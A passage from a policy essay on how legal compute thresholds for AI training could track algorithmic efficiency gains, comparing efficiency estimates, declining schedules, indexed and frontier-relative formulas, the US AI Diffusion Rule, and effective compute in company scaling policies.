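In this version, better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them. Once A is larger than T, further improvements in A have no effect, so capability under a fixed cap stops rising.

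The same paper also suggests that past improvements may have favoured large scale because developers were rapidly increasing their compute and so looked for methods that would work well at the next size up. If so, developers under a cap would start looking for methods that work well at small scale, and the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found there would poorly predict later progress.

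Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the choice of baseline also matters. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. For a threshold that legislators chose in 2023, the sensible baseline is a typical 2023 training method, since an older baseline can show rapid progress that doesn't affect how much compute a 2023 capability takes now.

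### What the estimates count

Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, revisited the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is that training, including post-training, becomes 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50, though he says this guess might change from day to day. The review also gives a wider 95% interval for the 2024 study, 1.5- to 64-fold a year, based on updated data.

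| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, judged by text prediction | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 10^22 FLOP | Selected changes in pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 10^16 FLOP | The same at small scale | 1.3-fold | not given |
| Scher | Catch-up, judged by benchmarks | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
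| Epoch AI (Ho's review) | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Part of the disagreement is about the measure of performance. Text-prediction loss improves smoothly and allows comparisons across a decade, but nobody writes a law to limit text prediction. Benchmarks are closer to what a regulator cares about. But models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark, so researchers can't follow it for long, and developers can train for the test. (A rate that comes from benchmarks also depends on someone testing finished models, which a regulator may hope to avoid.)

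The estimates also differ in how they treat data. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, training would have become a million times as efficient over that period, but the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including model-generated text, and much of the rest from the scale effects that Gundlach and colleagues describe. Gundlach and colleagues' rate is low partly because they ran no experiments on data and left it out of their total.

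A threshold meant to track a constant level of capability has to account for every saving in compute, whatever its source. If cleaner data lets a developer reach a dangerous capability with a tenth of the compute, the threshold has to fall tenfold. The source does affect which other developers can make the same saving. Any competent developer can copy a better algorithm from a published paper, but a small company can't match the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data.

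Distillation is the hardest case. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT and took only 3% of BERT's training compute to train. If an estimate leaves out the parent model's compute, this counts as an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. The gain is real for anyone with access to the parent. But as Ho notes, distillation doesn't by itself let a developer go beyond the best existing model, so it speeds catch-up progress much more than frontier progress.

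Evidence is scarcest for post-training, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it. The review cites estimates that single post-training techniques improve performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and that early reasoning models gained about tenfold on science and mathematics benchmarks. The 2024 study's rate covers only pre-training, so a regulator who lowers a threshold at that rate will lower it too slowly if such gains continue.

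The 2024 study also has a statistical problem. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that it treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. In reality, some companies have both better methods and more compute, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate in the study's equation. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of his study's estimate, and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

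Secrecy also makes an index based on published models too low, because the leading companies keep their best methods to themselves. If secret methods stay one year ahead of published ones, and efficiency triples every year, the index is too low by a factor of three but still grows at the right rate. If the secret lead widens, the growth rate is too low as well. Missing data can occasionally make the growth rate too high instead. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's score level earlier, plausibly with less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it. Including it could have made that very steep line less steep.

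Ho still thinks training efficiency probably improves several-fold a year, because different methods keep producing rates of that size. He also gives a comparison that needs no statistical model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, though both took about the same compute to train. From this comparison and other OpenAI models, he estimates a two- to fivefold gain a year.

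### Why falling prices are a poor substitute

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a figure that looks more precise. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reported that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and puts the fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

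This is the price of running a finished model. It depends on the cost of the hardware, the number of operations the model needs for each token, the number of tokens in its answer and the seller's profit margin. It doesn't depend on training compute, and a developer can even cut the running cost by using more training compute, if it trains a small model on far more text than usual. The two measures can move in opposite directions. The newer of the two Qwen models took a tenth as much compute to train as the older one, but Scher notes that it costs more to run because it writes much longer answers.

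A 13-fold reduction would take a trigger of 10^25 FLOP to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP after one year. The 2.7-fold rate that Ho and colleagues measured for pre-training would take it to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The 13-fold figure, which is based on prices, might be close to the true rate of catch-up progress, but only by coincidence.

In another paper, Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate efficiency from the other influences on price. They found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. The fall was about threefold a year when they looked only at open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and allowed for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares this threefold figure with the 2024 study's estimate and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three imply halving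 times of seven and a half, eight and six months, respectively. Their similarity is only limited reassurance, because the price study is about running models and the 2024 study is about training them.

### When the rate itself changes

These rates are all averages over a year or more, and progress may be much less regular than an average suggests. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. They expect long periods of small refinements with an occasional large jump. This supports Erben and colleagues' objection to lowering a threshold at a steady rate. Breakthroughs are also hard to predict, because a method that works very well at large scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment.

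Measuring over shorter periods doesn't solve this. OpenAI's GPT-5 performed similarly to xAI's Grok 4, released about a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out in its review that a fivefold gain in one month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. Measuring over long periods hides changes in the rate. Ho and colleagues looked for a speed-up in their data from 2012 to 2023 and found a pronounced difference only between the years before and after the start of 2017. They had too few models to detect a smaller change.

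The rate may be changing now, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

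The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

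A common assumption is that index scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If so, for scores to rise twice as fast, the yearly gain in training efficiency has to much more than double. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Doubling the pace of scores requires effective compute to grow by 13.5 × 13.5, or about 180-fold. If training compute still grows only 4.5-fold, efficiency has to improve about 40-fold a year, rather than sixfold. For scores rising 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's figure for all developers, the same calculation gives about 8.5-fold.

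These numbers are only illustrations. The 4.5-fold growth rate comes from the whole industry between 2018 and 2024, and some of the improvement in scores may come from models using more computing time on each answer. METR measured progress at the frontier, mostly on tasks with clear answers, but a regulator who wants to hold capability constant needs the catch-up rate. Still, a moderate acceleration in benchmark scores can imply a very large change in efficiency.

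Regulators would have had trouble finding this out for themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers. If that is true, Anthropic has efficient methods that its competitors lack, and an index based on published models will miss those methods until they spread.

The acceleration may exceed a factor of two. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research. Based on METR's report, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. A few days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Cotra, who works at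 METR but did not take part in the assessment, also calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

That is a long way to extrapolate from about a year of faster progress at one company. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimate of threefold a year comes from a period when people did nearly all of the research, so a regulator who uses it for 2027 is assuming that AI's growing contribution makes little difference.

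## Writing a schedule or formula for the threshold

Legislators can let a threshold change without passing a new law each time. They can list its future values in advance, divide it by a published efficiency index, or keep it at a fixed distance from the largest training runs. Automatic rules spare the regulator a political fight over every change, but any mistake in a rule's design carries into each update until someone amends the rule.

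### A declining schedule

Yudkowsky (2023) made an early call for a falling threshold in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in *TIME* magazine in March 2023. An open letter had recently proposed a six-month pause in AI development, but Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would cap the compute anyone may use for training, keep lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient, and track every AI chip sold.

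Yudkowsky gave no starting value and no rate. A declining schedule needs both:

threshold(*t*) = starting value / 2^(*t*/*H*)

Here *t* is the number of months since the start, and *H* is the halving time in months. Legislators would calculate the values once and print them in the law next to their dates.

The drafters need to predict only how fast efficiency will improve, but they must do so years ahead. Once the law is in force, no developer can change the schedule by hiding or publishing data. Lobbyists can still press for a high starting threshold or slow reductions during drafting, and later for a delay before each reduction.

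Developers can also try to lower the amount of compute counted instead of raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. A regulator could count the total, 10^26 FLOP, or only one component, 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, because combining models mostly reuses abilities that already exist, though they concede that developers could hide compute this way. Developers would be more tempted to do so under a lower threshold, because it would cover more projects.

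The main advantage of a schedule is that developers can plan around it. Erben and colleagues estimate that companies plan their infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training starts, and a schedule would let them look up which rules will apply when it does.

Legislators also have to decide how far ahead to commit. The US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, faced a similar question in January 2025, when it limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) fixed each country's allocation for 2025 to 2027. In the accompanying questions and answers, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the agency called this a three-year roadmap and declined to give later figures because security needs, geopolitics and the industry were all changing.

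A compute schedule could also stop after three years, but the law would have to state what happens next. If the threshold stays at its last value, it becomes outdated again. For a cap, the safer default is to keep lowering it at the same rate until legislators agree on a new schedule.

### What a wrong rate costs

Suppose a threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP. The table shows where it should be under three halving times, close to the top, middle and bottom of Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for pre-training.

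| Years since the start | Halving every 14 months (FLOP) | Halving every 8 months (FLOP) | Halving every 5 months (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^22 | 25 |

Suppose legislators set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and schedule it to halve every eight months, but the compute needed for a given capability actually halves every five. After three years, the threshold is 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but matching the original capability takes only 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer just below the threshold gets performance that would have taken 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, 6.5 times what the legislators meant to allow. The agency hears about such models late or not at all if the threshold is a trigger, and anyone may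 lawfully train them if it is a cap.

Suppose the true halving time is 14 months. The original capability still takes 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 3.8 times too low. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, the law covers training runs that cost between $0.6 million and $2.3 million, none of which can reach the capability that worried the legislators. If the threshold is a trigger, small developers pay for paperwork and tests, and the agency spends its time on harmless models; if it is a cap, these projects don't happen.

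The factor by which the threshold is wrong doubles every 13 months in the first case and every 19 months in the second. A fixed safety margin therefore works only for a limited time. If the drafters had halved every value in the schedule as a precaution, they would have been protected against the faster rate for 13 months. To stay protected for longer, they have to be cautious about the rate as well as the starting value.

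The 25-fold spread also understates the problem, because it comes from a single study of pre-training. Scher's 80% range for catch-up progress, the rate that matters for a trigger, runs from 2-fold to 200-fold a year. After three years, the correct threshold could be from 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^18, which a single H100 can perform in about an hour. No three-year schedule could be sensible at both ends of that range.

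### Dividing by an efficiency index

Legislators can avoid forecasting the rate if they let the threshold follow measured progress:

threshold(*t*) = starting value / efficiency index(*t*)

If the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and the index reaches 23 after three years, the threshold falls to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as under the eight-month schedule. If methods improve faster and the index reaches 147 instead, the threshold falls to 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP without an amendment to the law.

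The hard part is defining the index. The law has to specify a base date, a measure of performance, the size of the models to compare and whether efficiency gains from data, distillation and post-training count. It also has to name a publisher and a fallback if the publisher stops or misses a deadline. Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from 1.3-fold to 20-fold a year, largely because researchers made different choices on these points. If legislators leave the choices open, whoever calculates the index will in effect set the threshold.

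An index also lags behind algorithmic progress, because researchers learn that a capability now takes a fifth of the compute only when someone trains a model that shows it. This delay may be tolerable for a trigger, since the agency misses the first such model but covers the later ones. A cap is supposed to prevent that first model, so a treaty body would have to measure efficiency on weaker models and assume that the compute needed for the dangerous capability is falling at the same rate.

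Developers supply most of the data, so they can influence the result. A company that wants a high threshold can keep its training compute secret to keep its efficient models out of the index. Understating the compute used to train one impressive model could help a company that wants to burden smaller rivals. A single false figure can change the result a great deal if the index follows the models that set records for low compute, as Scher's estimate does.

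Erben and colleagues suggest two checks on reported compute. Developers would have to calculate it both from their hardware and from the model's size and data, and regulators would investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The second check is hard to interpret under an indexed threshold, because unusually good performance may mean either that the developer under-reported its compute or that training has become more efficient and the threshold should fall. The regulator can't tell which without looking into how the developer trained the model.

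Erben and colleagues say the enforcement authority could instead produce some of the data itself by running ablation studies, removing improvements from a model one at a time as Gundlach and colleagues did. The index would then depend less on companies' reports. But the authority could test only the methods it knows about, and experiments at the scale of leading models cost too much.

A sudden breakthrough is hard to handle even with perfect data. If a new method cuts compute needs tenfold, the formula lowers the threshold tenfold at the next update, and many developers' ordinary projects become regulated at once. The law can limit how far the threshold falls in one update, but the threshold then stays too high until later updates lower it further.

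### Following the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold is easier to calculate. In the example that Erben and colleagues give, the regulator sets it a factor of ten below the largest known training run:

threshold(*t*) = largest known run(*t*) / 10

The regulator needs to know only how much compute went into one training run. The formula misses efficiency gains because it doesn't account for how well the developer used that compute.

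Suppose the largest run uses 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 10^25. Over the next year, the largest run grows 4.5-fold and training methods become three times as efficient. The threshold rises to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a model trained just below it performs as well as one trained with 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP would have a year earlier. If the largest run produced the best model at the start of the year, this new model is better, but its developer has no duties. At these rates, other developers can match any record-setting model with a run below the threshold after about 11 months. If compute needs instead fall 20-fold a year, Scher's best guess for catch-up progress, they can do so after about six months.

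The threshold doesn't fall if the largest training run stops growing, either. If that run stayed at 10^26 FLOP while efficiency tripled, the threshold would stay at 10^25 and the performance allowed below it would triple. Even if leading developers switched to smaller runs, the old record would remain the largest known run. Drafters could fix this last problem by counting only runs from the past year or two.

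None of this matters much to a regulator who only wants early warning of new abilities. But the workload may still be unmanageable, because the number of models within a factor of ten of the frontier can vary widely. When Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP by three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to about 2,000 models.

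The leading developers have the most influence over this kind of threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a company plans a model at 1.5 × 10^25. If it persuades the regulator that someone has completed a run of 2 × 10^26, the threshold doubles and the planned model falls below it. A leading developer can also choose not to disclose a record run, which keeps the threshold low for its smaller competitors. Erben and colleagues warn about such strategic disclosure. As a partial remedy, they suggest basing the threshold on the overall growth trend of frontier models instead of a single run, so that one false report has less effect.

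They also point out that the rule makes planning harder, because a company's duties depend on the size of a run that a competitor may not yet have announced.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which set the chip allocations, also contained a moving compute threshold. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model is closed if its developer doesn't publish them. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download.

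The threshold could move because of a further exemption. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's analysis, the rule did not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than the minimum needed to match the most advanced open-weight model. If *M*(*t*) stands for that minimum, the threshold was

threshold(*t*) = the larger of 10^26 and *M*(*t*)

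The reasoning is easy to follow. Keeping a model's weights inside the United States achieves little if foreigners can already download something better.

Suppose someone publishes an open model that nobody could match with less than 6 × 10^26 operations. The threshold rises to that figure, and American companies can freely export closed models trained with less. If better methods then cut the minimum to a third, the threshold falls to 2 × 10^26, unless a stronger open model has appeared. Unlike a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run, this one adjusts for gains in efficiency. But it could never fall below 10^26, so it would not have covered later models that reached the same abilities with less compute than that.

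The minimum is also very hard to determine. The compute used to train the best open model is only an upper limit, because a company with better secret methods might match that model with much less. Judging whether two models perform equally well also requires a capability evaluation.

*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the exemption as covering closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open ones, even above 10^26 operations. On this reading the exemption depends on the model's performance, whereas on Perkins Coie's it depends on training compute. If the minimum is 6 × 10^26 operations and a company uses 8 × 10^26 to train a model weaker than the best open one, it needs a licence on Perkins Coie's reading but not on Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's.

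Anyone able to train a strong model, including a foreign developer, could raise the threshold for everybody by publishing it. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the online forum *LessWrong*, argues that the exemptions made the control on weights largely symbolic. That seems fair if the aim was to keep powerful models away from rivals. The mechanism would suit a treaty cap even less, since a single open release, lawful or not, would let everyone else train up to the same level.

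The threshold was never tested in practice. Perkins Coie put 10^26 operations at roughly twice the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so the control covered no existing model. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

The rule remained legally in effect on 12 May 2026, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Bureau sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of it in February but withdrew the final rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) also found no formal rescission,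 though people often describe the rule as rescinded.

### Review interval, lag and step size

Any rule that depends on data needs a review interval, and the threshold has to remain suitable until the next review. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover only leading models, so they recommend raising it to allow twofold headroom for a six-month interval. A regulator who wants to hold capability constant needs a margin that lowers the threshold instead.

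The margin also has to cover the lag, meaning the age of the data when a new value takes effect. If *I* is the review interval and *L* the lag, both in months, the regulator should divide the calculated threshold by

2^((*I* + *L*)/*H*)

If compute needs halve every eight months, a six-month interval and a six-month lag give a margin of 2.8. If they halve every five months, the margin is 5.3. Without a margin, a threshold based on the latest index will be too high from its first day.

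Shorter intervals reduce the margin, but the steps can become smaller than the uncertainty in compute estimates. The European Commission accepts a 30% error in reported compute, and Erben and colleagues cite research in which the two standard ways of estimating it differ by up to a factor of two. Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method matters little while frontier compute grows about fourfold a year, but it matters more when the threshold moves in small steps. At a halving time of eight months, a six-month step lowers the threshold by a factor of only 1.7, which is less than the possible twofold difference between estimates. A simple alternative is to halve the threshold each time the index doubles.

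Very large steps cause other problems. If the threshold fell at the same rate but only in factors of ten, it would move about every 27 months. Just before each move it would be nearly ten times too high, unless the regulator moved it early. Developers would also have a strong reason to start their runs shortly before the deadline. Erben and colleagues expect some strategic timing under any predictable review cycle. They mention emergency procedures for unexpected breakthroughs and minimum periods between adjustments for stability, but a law that contains both has to state which takes priority.

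### Direction and floor

Drafters must also decide whether the threshold may rise again. Developers rarely forget how to train efficiently, so a correctly measured index should almost never fall, but in practice it will sometimes fall because researchers correct a mistake. If the threshold can only go down, it will stay too low after such a correction. Suppose successive reviews put the index at 5, 12 and 7, and the 12 came from a company that had under-reported its compute. The threshold would stay at a twelfth of its starting value, instead of a seventh, until the true index reached 12.

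A rule that lets the threshold rise or fall can undo such errors, but every review then gives companies a chance to lobby for an increase. One compromise is to make reductions automatic but require a deliberate decision, with published reasons, for any increase. This suits a cap, because setting a cap too high is a more serious mistake than setting it too low.

A floor is a value below which the automatic rule can't lower the threshold. It protects university groups and hobbyists, and stops a faulty index from bringing ordinary computing under the law. Suppose legislators choose 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the EU's lighter duties begin. A threshold that starts at 10^25 reaches this floor after nearly eight years if the compute needed for a given capability halves every 14 months, after about four and a half if it halves every eight, and in less than three if it halves every five. From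 then on, the threshold no longer holds capability constant, so the law should require a decision, well before that date, about what will replace it.

### Runs under way and older models

Lowering the threshold during a training run can put the run out of compliance even if it was lawful when it began. Erben and colleagues note that runs typically take two to six months, and propose that regulators publish non-binding projected ranges for future thresholds so that developers can plan around them.

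Binding notice is safer for developers, but it gives algorithmic progress more time to make the threshold out of date. A company settles a model's basic design one to three months before training, so nine months' notice would protect nearly everyone who has reached that stage. But if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2.2 during the notice period. The regulator must either accept a threshold that is out of date by that much or announce a lower one to compensate.

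Legislators could instead give short notice and exempt runs that have already started. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly let chips already on their way to a buyer on 15 May 2025 continue under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June. A deadline would be useful for training runs too, because without one a developer could start a small run just before a reduction and keep adding compute to it for years. Erben and colleagues expect some companies to move towards continuous training, which has no clear start or end and would make this easy. A law could require developers to register each run's planned compute and finishing date, and end the exemption for any run that exceeds either.

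If finished models remain subject to the threshold that applied when their training began, the law needs a test for when further training turns an old model into a new one. The AI Diffusion Rule had such a test for closed models built from open ones. Perkins Coie explains that these models were controlled if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. The two limits are equal when the total is 10^26 operations, the rule's basic threshold.

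The fixed limit would soon be far too generous in a law with a falling threshold. Once the threshold had fallen to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a developer could add more than 50 times that amount of compute to an old model before it counted as new. The limit would have to fall with the threshold, and even a quarter of the threshold may be too much, because some post-training techniques achieve a lot with very little compute. Scher and colleagues' treaty proposal is stricter. It caps post-training compute at a tenth of the cap on training.

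The rule set a separate limit for approved data-centre operators abroad, who could fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of the operations used to train the original (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, AGORA's unofficial copy of the regulation). A law that borrows this limit should state that it applies to all rounds of fine-tuning combined. Otherwise a developer could run four rounds at 24% each and nearly double the compute in the model.

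## Counting in effective compute

Legislators could keep the threshold fixed, rather than moving it by a schedule or an index, and measure training runs in effective compute. A model's effective compute is the amount of compute it would have taken to match the model's performance using the methods of a base year, so a run with better methods counts as a larger run.

Let P₀(C) be the performance that base-year methods reach with C FLOP. If a new model performs at level P₁, its effective compute is the value of C at which

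P₀(C) = P₁

When the new methods are better by the same factor *e* at every scale, this reduces to

effective compute = *e* × training compute

A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP with methods five times as efficient as the base year's therefore counts as 10^26 effective FLOP. If the law's threshold is set at that level, the developer has reached it, although its chips performed only a fifth as many operations.

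Multiplying a model's training compute by five has the same effect as dividing the threshold by five. So if a regulator takes a single multiplier *e* from an industry-wide index and applies it to every model, the new unit changes only the wording of the law. Effective compute makes a difference only when each model gets its own multiplier. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but one has methods five times as good as the base year's and the other has methods only twice as good. An index of five would put both models at 10^26. With individual multipliers, the less efficient company's model counts as only 4 × 10^25 and falls below the threshold. Individual multipliers would also catch a company whose secret methods are well ahead of the index. But the regulator would have to work out a multiplier for every model, and every developer would want its own to be small.

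### How the measure changes the answer

To find a multiplier, researchers train a series of models with base-year methods, fit a curve through the results, and read off the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. Small errors in the score turn into large errors in compute. Here is an invented curve for loss, with the same general shape as real scaling laws:

L(C) = 1.7 + 0.5 × (C / 10^24)^(−0.1)

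A new model with a loss of 2.015 matches a base-year model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If its loss were 2.025, its effective compute would be 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and if its loss were 2.005, it would be 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A half-percent change in loss therefore changes effective compute by about a third.

The choice of measure can matter even more, because methods don't improve every ability equally. The next table gives invented figures for one model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP by a developer that concentrated on mathematical reasoning.

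| Measure | Compute that base-year methods would need (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 6 × 10^25 | 3 |
| Knowledge benchmark | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics benchmark | 4 × 10^26 | 20 |
| All three, equally weighted | 1.1 × 10^26 | 5.3 |

Heim and Koessler point out that a model's loss on held-out text, which the developer kept out of the training data, may not reflect what the model can do in the world. Effective compute based on loss is therefore no better a guide to risk than plain training compute, though it appears to be better. Benchmark scores are closer to what worries regulators, but they can jump suddenly, and a perfect score has no equivalent in compute. Scores also depend on when in a model's development someone tests it and which prompting techniques the tester may use.

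Heim and Koessler suggest that a standard basket of benchmarks could one day make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. But the benchmarks would have to be weighted, and the choice of weights can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. With equal weights (a geometric mean of the multipliers), the model in the table is just above a threshold of 10^26. If mathematics gets a tenth of the weight and the other two measures share the rest, the model's effective compute is 6.7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

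Comparisons with a fixed base year also rely more on extrapolation as time passes, because nobody will train a huge model with 2023 methods in 2028 just to extend the curve. A regulator could instead compare each year's methods with the previous year's and multiply the results, much as statisticians link price indices, but the errors would multiply too. If three yearly estimates were each too high by a factor of 1.5, their product would be too high by a factor of about 3.4.

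### Adjusted thresholds for reporting

The idea of adjusting legal thresholds in this way came up in 2023, after the US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Regulators would estimate how much compute it takes to reach a worrying capability with standard methods. A company would have to report if it used that much compute, or if it reached the same capability with less. Regulators would revise the estimate as better methods became standard.

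One objection to counting in effective compute is that complicated rules are harder to enforce. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can check a claim about raw compute without learning how the customer trains its models. But it can't check a multiplier for algorithmic efficiency this way. If the threshold only decides who reports to the government, it mainly has to cover the most powerful models at any given time. A simple count of operations can do that as long as the most powerful models also take the most compute to train.

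A cap based on a raw count would miss dangerous models that an efficient developer could train with few operations. The extra complexity of counting effective compute may therefore be justified, provided that someone can determine the multiplier before training ends.

### How companies used the unit

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when a model has improved enough to need new tests for dangerous capabilities. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give warning while a model was still about a factor of six in effective compute away from being dangerous. Because that buffer was larger than the fourfold step, a model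 that passed one round of tests was unlikely to become dangerous before the next.

OpenAI chose a smaller step, promising to evaluate its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI would also test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, to find out the worst the model could do. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set the step at sixfold.

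If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute doubles in a little over three months, grows fourfold in about six months and sixfold in about eight. If AI progress runs at twice that pace, all three intervals halve. Unlike a fixed calendar, a step in effective compute therefore adjusts to the speed of progress.

Anthropic loosened the scheme in October 2024. It kept the fourfold step but extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the sixfold buffer. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not use its techniques to make the confident predictions the buffer required.

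Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required a full assessment when a model's effective compute increased by a factor of four or more. The company planned to measure this on a weighted collection of datasets in areas such as coding and science, whereas the 2023 policy had given loss on a test set as its example. The company called its method an open research question. It had no metric for gains from fine-tuning and similar techniques, so it required new tests once six months of them had accumulated.

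The 2025 policy also set something close to a cap on effective compute. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could put in place immediately, the company would not train another model of "comparable or greater capabilities", defined as at least the same effective compute. It would monitor any new model during pre-training and, if that model caught up with the earlier one, pause training until the stronger security was in place.

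The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes the fourfold step. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but the policy doesn't define that phrase with a number. In a footnote, the policy still combines growth in compute and in efficiency into an "effective scaleup" to explain what a doubled pace of progress would mean.

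Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite without mentioning effective compute. It said that capability levels in general had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and that the science of evaluation could not establish whether a model had passed them. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A more precise unit for the size of a training run would not have resolved this uncertainty.

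Reasoning models changed what OpenAI thought it had to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so the company releases better models more often. For each deployment the framework covers, OpenAI promises to measure the capabilities it tracks most closely. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that some improvements now come without a major new training run. A company that waited for training to double before testing again could miss these improvements.

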